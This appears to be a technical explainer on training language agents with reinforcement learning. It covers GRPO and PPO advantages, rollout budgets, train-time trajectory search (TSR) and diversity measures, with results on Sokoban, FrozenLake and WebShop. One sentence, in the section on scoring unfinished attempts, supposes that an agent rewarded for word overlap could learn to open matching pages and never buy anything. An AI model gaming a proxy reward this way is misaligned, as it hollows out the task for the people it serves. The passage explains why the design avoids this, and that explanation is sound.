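# Exploitation and exploration in training language agents: rollout quality and diversity across tasks

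## How language agents learn from their own attempts

A language agent is a large language model that acts in an environment over several turns. At each turn it reads an observation and writes an action, until the task ends. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the better attempts more probable. The training data are the agent's own attempts, with no correct solutions supplied, so what it can learn depends on how good those attempts are and which tasks they cover.

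Researchers can work separately on the quality of attempts at each task and the variety among tasks. In *TSR*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) call the first exploitation and the second exploration, and observe that better attempts do not by themselves guarantee enough variety. The reason lies in how the training loop works.

### One shopping request, followed through a training step

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests. The agent sees a search page, a results page, a product page or a product details page. It can type a query or click a button, and the episode ends when it clicks "Buy".

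One request in the shop is to find a wall-mounted, easy-to-clean TV stand in white and brown for under 130 dollars and buy it within ten actions. A request like this is a task instance, a concrete problem with its own starting state. Each training step begins by sampling P task instances, such as this one. The agent then makes L complete attempts, or rollouts, at each instance, and these L rollouts form a group. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 8 task instances with 16 rollouts each. Djuhera and colleagues used 16 task instances with 16 rollouts each, for 256 rollouts per step.

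Rollouts in a group differ because the agent samples its actions. The model in training is a policy, a probability distribution over actions given the history so far. In one rollout from Wang and colleagues, a model with 3 billion parameters searched for "white+brown tv stand living room", opened a floating stand priced at 90.79 dollars, and clicked "buy now" on the seventh turn. The rollout's return, or total reward, was 1. In another, a smaller model asked for beige cushions kept clicking through the colour options and chose black on its ninth turn. It bought nothing and received no reward.

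Once every rollout has a return, the algorithm calculates each rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than some baseline. The algorithm then updates the policy, raising the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowering the probability of the rest, and the next step starts with new rollouts from the changed policy. Wang and colleagues found that agents learned faster when each batch of rollouts was used for one update rather than five or ten.

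### The objective and the advantage

The quantity to maximise is an average over tasks of an average over rollouts:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid u)}\big[R(\tau)\big]\Big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}R(\tau_{ij})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, u for a task instance from the pool 𝒟, τ for a rollout and R(τ) for its return. The outer average depends on which tasks the trainer sampled, and the inner average depends on what the agent did on each task.

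Policy-gradient methods climb this objective by following

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid \tau_{<t})\,\hat A_t\Big]$$

The update pushes the log-probability of each action $a_t$, given the history before it, up or down in proportion to its advantage $\hat A_t$. Using the raw return instead would also work on average, but the estimate would be much noisier. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action removes some of that noise without changing the expected gradient.

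Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Two of them, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), dominate current practice, according to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from the group itself:

$$\hat A_j=\frac{R_j-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_L)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_L)}$$

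When the score arrives only at the end, every token of rollout j receives the same advantage, which is a crude way to assign credit. An agent that finds the right stand, opens its page and picks the right colour, but never clicks "Buy", gets a return of zero. GRPO then makes the three good moves less likely, along with the failure to buy.

### The group that teaches nothing

Suppose four attempts at the TV stand task have returns 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the successful rollout more likely and the three failures less likely.

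Now suppose all four returns are 1. Every return equals the mean, so the numerators and the standard deviation are all zero, and the formula gives 0/0. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. Others add a small constant to the denominator, which also makes the advantage zero. The rewards therefore contribute nothing to the update when all four attempts are perfect or all four fail.

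Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for a group's contribution to the gradient. If returns are 0 or 1 and k of the group's L rollouts succeed, the contribution is the average log-probability gradient of the successful rollouts minus that of the failed ones, multiplied by √(k(L−k))/L. This multiplier is the standard deviation of the returns within the group, or return spread. For four rollouts, it is 0.5 with two successes, 0.433 with one or three, and zero with none or four.

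Such groups are common. An agent that succeeds at a task with probability p produces a unanimous group of L rollouts with probability p^L + (1−p)^L, which is about 66% at p = 0.9 with four rollouts. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to the measured difficulty of 215,608 mathematics problems and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The share also changes during training. *DAPO* (2025) trained a model on competition mathematics and recorded a steady rise in problems that the model solved on every attempt. Unanimous groups also occur with agents that call software tools, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls the prompts that produce them "zero-variance prompts".

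Returns of 0 and 1 are a simplification for WebShop. In the original version, a purchase earns the fraction of the request's conditions that it meets, scaled down if the product is of the wrong type. A request for waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue for under 90 dollars has four conditions, so the right shoe in the wrong colour earns 0.75. Under GRPO, a group gives no learning signal only when all its returns are equal, and partial credit makes such ties rarer. However, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the returns, so a group with returns 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 gets the same advantages as one with 1, 0, 0, 0.

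### What PPO's critic changes

PPO takes its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the future return from each state. Wang and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues both use settings under which an action's advantage reduces to the reward that followed it minus the critic's prediction for the state in which the agent acted.

Suppose the four rollouts again receive rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1, and the critic predicts 0.8 at the start of the task. Each rollout's opening action has an advantage of +0.2, so the update reinforces all four. A group with identical rewards can therefore still provide a training signal under PPO. Once the critic predicts 1, the advantage is zero here too. The critic can also distinguish between turns within a rollout, since its prediction may jump when the agent opens the right product page.

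PPO requires a second model to estimate state values. This model is usually similar in size to the first and is hard to train when only the final token earns a reward. Results on agents are mixed. Wang and colleagues found that PPO was steadier than GRPO on Sokoban but less steady on FrozenLake, two puzzles described below. They suspect that chance events in FrozenLake make state values too hard to predict, though they did not test that explanation separately.

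PPO clips its updates to limit how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Its objective uses the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Once the ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further outside that range no longer improves the objective. GRPO uses the same clipping method, taken from PPO.

### Three test environments

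Most of the experiments on search and task selection for agents discussed here use the same three environments.

Sokoban is a warehouse puzzle on a small grid. The agent must push a box onto a target and can never pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. Djuhera and colleagues give an example in which the obvious first move, pushing the box towards the target, wedges it against a wall, and the agent then circles until the episode ends. Moves have predictable results, and the agent receives feedback at every step. It gets +1 for a box on target, −1 for a box off target, +10 for finishing and −0.1 per action. Because of the penalty per action, solutions of different lengths have different returns, so returns can vary even within a group of four successes.

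In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and slips sideways otherwise. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The return depends on luck as well as the agent's choices, and Wang and colleagues show a rollout in which the agent chose a poor move, slipped, and still received the full reward. Rewards are also rare early on. Before training, the smaller of the two models that Djuhera and colleagues tested reached the goal in 6.4% of attempts. If all lakes were equally hard, about 35% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success. Lakes differ in difficulty, so the true share is probably higher.

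WebShop is predictable like Sokoban, since the same click always leads to the same page. It is difficult because the agent must match a loosely worded request to a product and learns whether it did so only after the purchase. Djuhera and colleagues allow ten turns in WebShop, compared with five in the two grid puzzles.

### Exploration and exploitation in the classical sense

The standard illustration of the exploration–exploitation trade-off is a slot machine with two arms and unknown payouts. Wang and colleagues use one as a fourth test. The "Phoenix" arm always pays 0.15. The "Dragon" arm pays 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.25 per pull.

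A player who tries each arm once will, three times out of four, get 0.15 from Phoenix and nothing from Dragon. If the player then always pulls the arm with the better record, they never pull Dragon again and earn 150 over a thousand pulls, when Dragon would have paid 250 on average. Pulling the arm with the best record is exploitation, and pulling the other one to learn more about it is exploration. Without exploration the player cannot discover the better arm, but exploration can also mislead, since five trial pulls of Dragon would still pay nothing 24% of the time. Exploration and exploitation trade off because each pull can go to only one arm.

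In the bandit problem, exploitation and exploration describe the choice of an action. Djuhera and colleagues apply the terms to the make-up of a training batch, where exploitation means high-return rollouts and exploration means varied task instances. The clearest similarity between the two settings is that exploitation and exploration share a budget.

### The question of the budget

A training step with 256 rollouts can cover 16 task instances with 16 rollouts each, 64 with 4, or 4 with 64. More rollouts per task make the comparison within the group more reliable and a rare success more likely, but they don't improve the average attempt, since every draw from the same policy has the same expected return. To get better attempts, the trainer has to generate alternatives and keep the good ones (train-time search), which uses up rollouts. Variety across tasks also uses rollouts, whether the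 trainer spreads them over more starting states or samples extra tasks and updates only on the informative ones (instance filtering).

Simple statistics favour spreading out. The variance of the estimated average return is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{tasks}}}{P}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollouts}}}{P\,L}$$

where the first σ² measures how much tasks differ in average return and the second how much rollouts differ within a task. With P × L fixed, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as P grows. A theoretical analysis of training on human preferences, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), likewise favours more prompts over more rollouts per prompt when every rollout costs the same. Taken to the limit, this recommends a single rollout per task, and then GRPO has no group to compare.

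Experiments suggest a compromise between more tasks and more rollouts per task. Wang and colleagues trained agents on Sokoban with a fixed batch size and tested them on other puzzles. Four rollouts per task gave 21.5% success on FrozenLake, compared with 12.5% for one or two and 18.0% for 32. On Sokoban, the allocation made little difference. Scores ranged from 19.5% to 21.1%, which is within the noise of a 256-problem test. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that the best split for single-turn mathematics depends on the total compute budget. More problems per batch work better when compute is scarce, and more rollouts per problem work better when it is plentiful.

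In these experiments the rollouts came straight from the policy, with no search to improve them. A trainer who can also improve the rollouts must decide whether to use a fixed budget of P × L rollouts for better attempts at each task or for more varied tasks. Another question is whether improving the attempts also increases variety across tasks.

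## Searching for better attempts during training

When an agent samples only one action per turn, an early mistake can ruin the task, and the agent then spends its remaining turns on an attempt that can no longer succeed. In Trajectory-Search Rollouts (TSR), the trainer tries several actions at each turn and continues from the better ones. Djuhera and colleagues took the idea from test-time search, in which a finished model produces several options and a program picks among them. They moved the search into training, so the finished agent acts without it.

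At each turn, the current policy proposes several candidate actions. The trainer executes each candidate in a copy of the environment, and a scoring function rates the result. The search keeps only the highest-scoring candidates and continues to the next turn. Once the rollouts are complete, PPO or GRPO updates the policy on them using the ordinary task reward, with the loss, advantage formula and clipping unchanged. The policy still proposes every action in the training data, but promising actions appear more often than they would without the search.

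### A box in the corner

Sokoban shows why it helps to steer an attempt before it is over. In this small layout, # is a wall, X the box, O the target and P the agent:

```
#####
##_O#
#_X_#
#P__#
#####
```

Suppose the agent has five turns and makes one move per turn. The solution is to step up, push the box right, step down, step right, and push the box up onto the target with the last move. A tempting alternative is to step right and push the box up, but this leaves the box stuck beside the target. The agent would have to stand inside the wall to the box's left to push it right, or inside the wall above the box to push it down.

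Each of the first four moves earns a reward of −0.1 on either path, so the early rewards don't show which attempt is better. Distance to the target doesn't show it either, because both pushes bring the box from two squares away to one. The rewards differ only on the fifth move, which earns 10.9 on the good path (1 for the box on target and 10 for finishing, minus 0.1) and −0.1 on the other, for total returns of 10.5 and −0.5.

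### Three search strategies

Djuhera and colleagues tested three kinds of search, which differ in when they compare alternatives. Best-of-N waits until the end. The policy makes N complete attempts at task instance u, and the trainer keeps the L with the highest scores:

$$\mathcal{G}_u=\operatorname{Top}_L\{\tau^{(1)},\dots,\tau^{(N)}\},\qquad \tau^{(n)}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid u)$$

Generating N = 32 attempts and keeping L = 16 takes twice as many rollouts as plain sampling. If five of the 32 attempts at a puzzle succeed, all five are kept, and the success rate in the training data rises from 16% to 31%. The individual attempts don't improve, however, since an agent that has pushed the box into the corner still plays that attempt to the end.

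Beam search compares partial attempts at every turn. It maintains a set $\mathcal{B}_t$ of B prefixes, meaning attempts up to turn t. The policy proposes M further actions from these prefixes, and the search keeps the B best results:

$$\mathcal{B}_{t+1}=\operatorname{Top}_B\{(\tau_m,a_m)\}_{m=1}^{M},\qquad \tau_m\in\mathcal{B}_t,\quad a_m\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau_m)$$

The main experiments used B = 2 and M = 4, with M counting all candidates in a turn. Higher-scoring prefixes get more of the four candidates, and a low-scoring prefix may get none. In the warehouse, a beam of two can keep both pushes and drop the trapped one when the last move succeeds. This is not guaranteed, because when scores are tied, the good prefix survives only by chance.

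Each tree of width B = 2 produces two rollouts, so a group of 16 takes eight trees. Each tree executes M = 4 actions per turn, so over five turns the group executes 8 × 4 × 5 = 160 actions per puzzle. Plain sampling executes 16 × 5 = 80, so the tree search executes M/B = 2 times as many.

Shallow lookahead builds one rollout at a time. At each turn the policy proposes M candidates, plays each one forward for up to D more turns, and commits to the candidate with the highest total score:

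$$m^*=\arg\max_{m\le M}\ \sum_{k=0}^{D} S\big(s^{(m)}_{t+k},a^{(m)}_{t+k}\big)$$

Here $a^{(m)}_t$ is candidate m, the later actions come from a single continuation by the policy, and S is the scoring function. Djuhera and colleagues used M = 4 and a depth of D = 2. This depth is one move too short for the warehouse, because the box needs three more moves to reach the target after the push to the right. After two moves, the good push and the bad one still look alike.

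Lookahead executes far more actions than beam search. For five turns the count per puzzle is

$$16\times4\times(3+3+3+2+1)=768,$$

where the bracket adds up the candidate's own action and its continuation, which gets shorter near the end of the episode. That is 9.6 times plain sampling, and the ratio for WebShop's ten turns is 10.8. To make this affordable, Djuhera and colleagues had the model generate candidates and continuations without written reasoning, which brought the measured compute per update down to about 1.7 to 2.1 times the baseline.

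### Scoring an unfinished attempt

Beam search and lookahead need a way to rate an attempt that has not finished. Sokoban's step-by-step rewards can serve, but FrozenLake and WebShop pay only at the end, so Djuhera and colleagues wrote simple progress scores for them. On FrozenLake the score is

$$S=-d(s_{t+1},g)-5\cdot\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}\text{ is a hole}]$$

where d counts the squares between the agent's new position and the goal g. Take an agent four squares from the goal. If it lands one square closer, the candidate scores −3. If it slides one square away, the score is −5, and if it lands in a hole three squares from the goal, the score is −8.

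The WebShop score is half of a measure of word overlap between the request and the current page, plus 1 for a milestone, such as reaching a product page or choosing a required option. If the request is for a white and brown TV stand, opening a product page with an overlap of 0.6 scores 1.3, while opening another page of search results with the same overlap scores 0.3.

These scores are used only to select which rollouts enter the training data. PPO and GRPO then compute advantages from the task reward alone. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards in search, which guide one decision and leave the model unchanged, from rewards in reinforcement learning, which alter the model's parameters. Keeping the two separate protects TSR because if the update rewarded word overlap, the agent could learn to open pages full of matching words and never buy anything.

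The FrozenLake score rates where the agent ended up, so a bad move followed by a lucky slide scores better than a good move followed by an unlucky one. Search therefore favours lucky actions as well as good ones. The final test does not have this bias, because the agent then acts without search and the ice slips as usual.

### The precedent in board games

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) proposed Expert Iteration, a method for training game-playing networks with search. The expert is a slow tree search that simulates thousands of games from a position before choosing a move. The apprentice is a fast neural network that learns to predict the expert's choice without searching. The improved apprentice then guides the next round of searches, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats.

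Expert Iteration was tested on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. A search guided by the apprentice beat the same search without guidance in 97% of games. Doubling the simulations in the unguided search produced a win rate of only 56%. Expert Iteration also produced stronger networks faster than a policy-gradient method without search.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built AlphaZero on the same cycle. In each position, the search returns a set of move probabilities π. Training pulls the network's own move probabilities p towards π and its value estimate v towards the game's result z, by minimising

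$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the last term keeps the network's weights small. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes search in such systems as a policy improvement that looks several steps ahead, where ordinary methods improve the policy greedily by one step.

TSR follows the same cycle, but its policy doesn't learn by imitating search results. It learns from the selected rollouts through their advantages, so a rollout that the search selected but that did worse than the rest of its group becomes less likely. An agent trained with TSR also doesn't search after training, whereas AlphaZero searches whenever it plays. Outside work on agents, *DeepSearch* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind both game systems, to train models that solve reasoning problems. It adds search for much the same reason as TSR, because a limited number of independent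 rollouts often misses the critical reasoning paths.

### Results on five environments

Djuhera and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, on Sokoban and FrozenLake, and only the larger one on WebShop. They used PPO for Sokoban and GRPO for the other two environments. The baseline used instance filtering alone: it generated plain rollouts and updated the model on the quarter of task instances with the widest spread in returns. The TSR runs applied the same filter after the search. The researchers trained each configuration three times and tested it on 256 held-out tasks without search.

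| Success rate of the 3B model (%) | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Instance filtering alone | 43.7 ± 1.6 | 48.7 ± 1.9 | 70.3 ± 1.8 |
| With best-of-N | 47.7 ± 1.5 | 51.0 ± 1.6 | 73.3 ± 1.5 |
| With lookahead | 49.5 ± 1.4 | 57.0 ± 1.4 | 82.3 ± 1.3 |
| With beam search | 52.3 ± 1.3 | 60.7 ± 1.2 | 85.3 ± 1.1 |

Beam search added 8.6 points on Sokoban, 12 on FrozenLake and 15 on WebShop. These gains are several times the standard deviation across runs (the ± values in the table). The 2.3 points that best-of-N added on FrozenLake are hard to distinguish from noise. Testing on 256 tasks also gives a sampling error of about three points when the success rate is near 50%, but this matters less here because all methods were tested on the same tasks. Beam search improved the smaller model by similar amounts, from 29.0% to 38.3% on Sokoban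 and from 19.7% to 30.0% on FrozenLake.

Lookahead executed nearly five times as many actions as beam search but did worse on all three tasks. Lookahead has to commit to a move at every turn, while beam search can keep an alternative to a doubtful move. How the trainer uses the extra actions seems to matter more than their number.

Agents trained with beam search also needed fewer turns in WebShop, averaging 5.8 compared with 6.8 for agents trained with filtering alone. This is partly because they succeeded more often, and a successful episode ends early. Differences in behaviour may also contribute. In one episode, an agent trained with filtering alone was looking for beige pillows, clicked on colour filters repeatedly, and ran out of turns without buying any.

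Djuhera and colleagues also tested two environments closer to practical work. In ALFWorld, an agent does chores in a text-based household, and in AppWorld, it writes code to operate several simulated apps. Here they replaced the hand-written scores with a value model, trained on the baseline's rollouts to predict eventual success from what the agent had observed so far. Beam search raised the 3B model's success rate from 69.8% to 84.7% on ALFWorld and from 20.4% to 31.5% on AppWorld. For a 7B model, it rose from 79.4% to 92.1% and from 28.7% to 40.6%. The gains were not much smaller for the larger model, though both models are far smaller than frontier models.

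The optimizer made little difference to the gain. On Sokoban, beam search added 7.7 points under GRPO and 8.6 under PPO. TSR also helps when combined with better credit assignment. GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) extends GRPO by finding states that several rollouts passed through and comparing the actions taken next. Adding TSR to GiGPO raised the success rate from 56.8% to 62.4% on FrozenLake and from 80.2% to 87.0% on WebShop. The combination beat TSR alone by only 1.7 points on each task, which is close to the variation between runs.

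### Extra rollouts, a good score, or the search itself

TSR with its usual settings generates twice as many rollouts as the baseline, so the extra sampling might explain the gain. Djuhera and colleagues therefore gave the baseline more plain rollouts per task while still training on 16 of them. Its FrozenLake success rate rose from 48.7% to 49.5% with twice as many rollouts and to 49.8% with four times as many. With four times as many, it also reached 45.2% on Sokoban and 72.8% on WebShop. All of these results are far below those of beam search with twice the original number of rollouts.

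Their tests of different beam settings include an even stricter comparison. With B = 2 and M = 2, beam search executes no more actions than plain sampling. It can still favor stronger attempts, because it may give both candidates to a strong prefix and none to a weak one. In this setting the 3B model reached 53.1% on Sokoban, 59.5% on FrozenLake and 83.4% on WebShop, nearly the same as with twice the budget. Beam search can therefore find better attempts without reducing the number of tasks in a batch, at least when a good score is available.

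The score is a more serious alternative explanation because the baseline had no access to it. The following controls on the 3B model separate the effect of the score from the effect of the search.

| How the trainer chose rollouts | FrozenLake (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instance filtering alone | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Progress score on complete rollouts | 55.6 | 79.2 |
| Progress score, best prefix at each turn | 56.9 | 80.6 |
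| Progress score, beam search | 60.7 | 85.3 |
| Task reward only, beam search | 53.4 | 75.9 |
| Policy's own confidence, beam search | 55.8 | 78.6 |
| Learned value model, beam search | 57.6 | 81.4 |
| Monte Carlo scoring, beam search | 59.1 | 82.9 |

More than half of TSR's improvement on FrozenLake and WebShop comes from knowledge of what progress looks like, which someone had to build into the score. Using the score to choose among complete rollouts accounts for 6.9 of the 12 points gained on FrozenLake, and searching turn by turn with a beam adds the other 5.1. On WebShop, the same two steps add 8.9 and 6.1 points. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that access to the score does not explain the gains. Beam search does beat every other use of the same score, but it adds less than half of the improvement on both tasks.

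Without that knowledge, the advantage of searching turn by turn is small. On FrozenLake, the task reward cannot rank one unfinished attempt above another. With only that reward, beam search reached 53.4% and best-of-N reached 51.0%. On WebShop, the figures were 75.9% and 73.3%.

Monte Carlo scoring gets more out of the same reward. The policy plays C continuations from each candidate to the end of the episode, and the candidate's score is their average return:

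$$\hat S_{\text{MC}}(\tau_{<t},a_t)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}R\big(\tau^{(c)}\big)$$

A candidate scores 0.25 if one in four of its continuations reaches the goal, and zero if it leads into a hole. Using these scores raised beam search to 59.1% on FrozenLake and 82.9% on WebShop, close to the results with hand-written scores. This is the best evidence that search can work without task-specific hints.

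However, the search requires many more actions than plain sampling. Even with one continuation per candidate, a five-turn task with the usual beam would take about 480 executed actions if no episode ended early, six times as many as plain sampling. Djuhera and colleagues therefore present the result as a robustness check, not a comparison at equal compute. They also compared Monte Carlo beam search with best-of-N task by task. On FrozenLake, only the agent trained with beam search succeeded in 23.2% of the matched pairs, and only the agent trained with best-of-N succeeded in 15.1%. Search during training thus improves the average, but the resulting agent is not better on every map.

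Errors in the score make beam search less effective, but it can still work. When Djuhera and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the score's range, beam search on FrozenLake fell from 60.7% to 56.2%. Doubling the noise lowered it to 55.5%. The clean score achieved about the same result on complete rollouts, so a noisy score can cancel the gain from beam search.

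### Training time

Search makes each update slower but reduces the number of updates needed to converge. On Sokoban, the 3B model with beam search converged after 90 updates instead of 180, and the total time was almost the same, 2.05 hours against 1.99. On FrozenLake, it took 100 updates instead of 170 and finished slightly sooner, in 1.45 hours against 1.57. On WebShop, it converged after 50 updates instead of 85 but took longer, 7.47 hours against 5.31, and the estimated number of arithmetic operations rose similarly.

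The WebShop agent took about 41% longer to train, and its success rate was 15 points higher. Training the baseline for longer would probably not have closed that gap, because its performance had already levelled off. Best-of-N improved less for the time it took, gaining three points on WebShop after 6.83 hours of training.

Larger search budgets make little difference. With six candidates per turn instead of four, beam search gained 1.1 points on Sokoban, 0.8 on FrozenLake and 0.6 on WebShop, all within the variation between runs.

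### Why too much search hurts

Very wide beams make the agent worse. Djuhera and colleagues varied the beam width on FrozenLake, always with twice as many candidates as prefixes, and measured how far the selected actions departed from the policy's own preferences. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q_{\text{search}}\,\|\,q_\pi)=\sum_a q_{\text{search}}(a)\log\frac{q_{\text{search}}(a)}{q_\pi(a)}$$

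where $q_\pi$ holds the policy's probabilities for the candidate actions and $q_{\text{search}}$ the probabilities after selection. It is zero when the search changes nothing.

| Beam width | KL divergence per step | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 60.7 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 60.9 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 53.8 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 45.1 |

The results barely change up to a width of ten. At a width of 30, the agent does worse than the 48.7% it reached with no search, even though the rollout budget was 3.75 times as large.

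Selecting the best of several candidates distorts the training data. Suppose the policy chooses the best opening move 10% of the time, and the search keeps that move whenever it appears. The move appears in 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of searches with four candidates, and in 99.8% with 60. With 60 candidates, almost all the training examples therefore open with a move that the policy makes only 10% of the time on its own.

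The policy gradient assumes that rollouts are sampled from the policy itself, but TSR selects them through search. An exact correction would weight each rollout by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the search. TSR doesn't use these weights, and Djuhera and colleagues accept that its estimate of the original gradient is biased. They rely on clipping to keep the updates safe. But the clipped ratio doesn't account for the search, and the selected data still determine the direction of each update.

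Selection also changes which situations the agent practises. After training, the agent has no search to remove its mistakes, so it will reach states that a wide beam would have pruned. Expert Iteration addresses this by collecting positions from the apprentice's own play and using the expert to choose a move for each. Anthony and colleagues chose these positions partly because they resemble the ones the network encounters at test time. In TSR, by contrast, the search determines the later states as well as the actions.

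Less varied rollouts may also help explain why performance drops with wide beams. At width two, the 16 rollouts for a task come from eight separate trees. At widths of 20 and 30 they all come from one tree, so many of them may share their opening moves. Performance drops between widths 10 and 20, as the number of trees falls from two to one. Drift from the policy probably matters too, since performance falls again between 20 and 30, where the number of trees stays the same. At width two, the entropy of the model's word choices on Sokoban declined much as it did under filtering alone, so it shows no sign of a similar loss of variety.

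Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* that pruning to the highest-scoring action at every turn can make the data differ from what the policy would produce and discard useful failures. Their method, PATR, scores partial attempts at intervals and stops the weak ones early, but keeps them in the group as negative examples.

They tested this choice on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with a 4-billion-parameter model. Leaving out the stopped attempts lowered the success rate from 27.2% to 25.8% with one scorer and from 26.0% to 23.4% with another. The rate fell with both scorers, but each drop is close to the sampling error of about two points for a test of this size. The comparison also used PATR's trees, not TSR's beams, so it supports the objection but doesn't show how much TSR loses by pruning. Pruning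 also changes the spread of returns that the instance filter relies on.

### Environments that can go back

Beam search and lookahead have to return to the middle of an attempt and try something else, while best-of-N only has to start the task again. In a grid puzzle, going back requires copying only a few variables. For AppWorld, Djuhera and colleagues had to save the apps' databases and the state of the agent's code interpreter at every branching point.

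Recent systems make this practical for larger environments. *SPROUT* (2026) trains software-engineering agents in small virtual machines and saves the whole filesystem and the agent's context after each turn. Each new branch runs in a fresh machine started from the saved files. Consecutive checkpoints share unchanged data, so storage grows with what the agent modified in that turn rather than the size of the environment. *DeltaBox* (2026) can return to an earlier state within milliseconds and create many copies of one state at once, which suits tree search and parallel training.

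Saving files is not always enough. A web page keeps part of its state in the browser's memory, so *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which trains agents on graphical interfaces, also saves the running processes. When it restores them, it closes old network connections so that each branch can open its own. Tests before and after restoring catch visible errors, but they cannot guarantee that two branches will behave identically when outside services are involved. Restoring a checkpoint also cannot undo an email the agent has sent or an order it has placed with a live shop. For environments that cannot be reset, Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the search may have to run in a learned model of the environment.

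## What diversity can mean in agent training

Search changes which attempts an agent learns from, so it may also change how varied the training data are. Researchers use the word "diversity" for at least four things: differences among the attempts at one task, among the returns of those attempts, among the tasks themselves, and in the agent's reasoning from one task to the next. A training run can have a lot of one kind of diversity and almost none of another.

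### Different attempts at one task

Within-task diversity is how much the rollouts for one task instance differ from each other. Agent researchers usually measure it by entropy. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability p to every possible choice, and the entropy of those probabilities is

$$H=-\sum p\log_2 p$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 1 bit when it has two equally likely choices. Wang and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues both report what they call rollout entropy, the average entropy over the tokens in the sampled responses.

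Entropy depends on wording as well as behaviour. A Sokoban agent might make the same five moves in all sixteen rollouts but introduce them with different text each time. Its entropy would be high, even though every rollout would earn the same return. Counting distinct action sequences would reveal the repetition.

Other measures compare finished responses. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) measured the variety among eight responses to each mathematics problem in three ways: the share of equations that were distinct, the variety of word sequences, and the average distance between the responses' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning).

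They also simulated how variety can disappear when the reward treats all correct methods alike. The simulated policy chose among 300 possible responses, including two correct methods that started out equally likely. Each update used a group of only 8, 16 or 32 samples, so one method sometimes appeared more often by chance and received more reinforcement, and these differences accumulated. In 92.4% of 900 runs with various settings, one method became so unlikely that it would appear less than once per group on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates.

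### Different returns

*RAGEN* treats the spread of returns within a group as a sign of diverse behaviour, but returns and behaviour can vary independently. If an agent solves a mathematics problem by eight different methods, every attempt gets a return of 1 and the spread is zero. Conversely, two WebShop rollouts may match click for click until one buys the TV stand and gets a return of 1, while the other runs out of turns and gets 0.

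The two-armed bandit is an even clearer case. An agent that always pulls Phoenix, which has a fixed payout, has a return spread of zero, while one that always pulls Dragon, the gamble, has a return spread of about 0.43. An agent that pulls each arm half the time varies its choices more than either, but its return spread is only about 0.31. In this game, return spread depends more on the randomness of Dragon's payout than on the variety of the agent's choices.

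### Different tasks

Task-level diversity is how many task instances contribute to an update and how different they are. Wang and colleagues measure the number by counting the distinct prompts in each cycle of rollouts and updates. In their experiment with a fixed batch size, training on more Sokoban layouts also raised the success rate on a version of the puzzle with a new vocabulary, from 20.2% with 32 rollouts per layout to 25.4% with four rollouts on each of eight times as many layouts.

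The number of task instances is a poor measure of their range. Sixteen requests for TV stands that differ only in their price limits count as sixteen task instances, and so do sixteen requests for unrelated products. The number also depends on whether the trainer counts before or after filtering. Djuhera and colleagues sampled 16 task instances per step, but only four contributed to the update after filtering.

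Varied tasks don't guarantee varied attempts. If an untrained agent walks into a wall on every attempt at each of sixteen layouts, task-level diversity is high, but within-task diversity and return spread are both zero. If the trainer instead runs 256 rollouts on one layout, the attempts and returns may vary widely, but task-level diversity is at its minimum.

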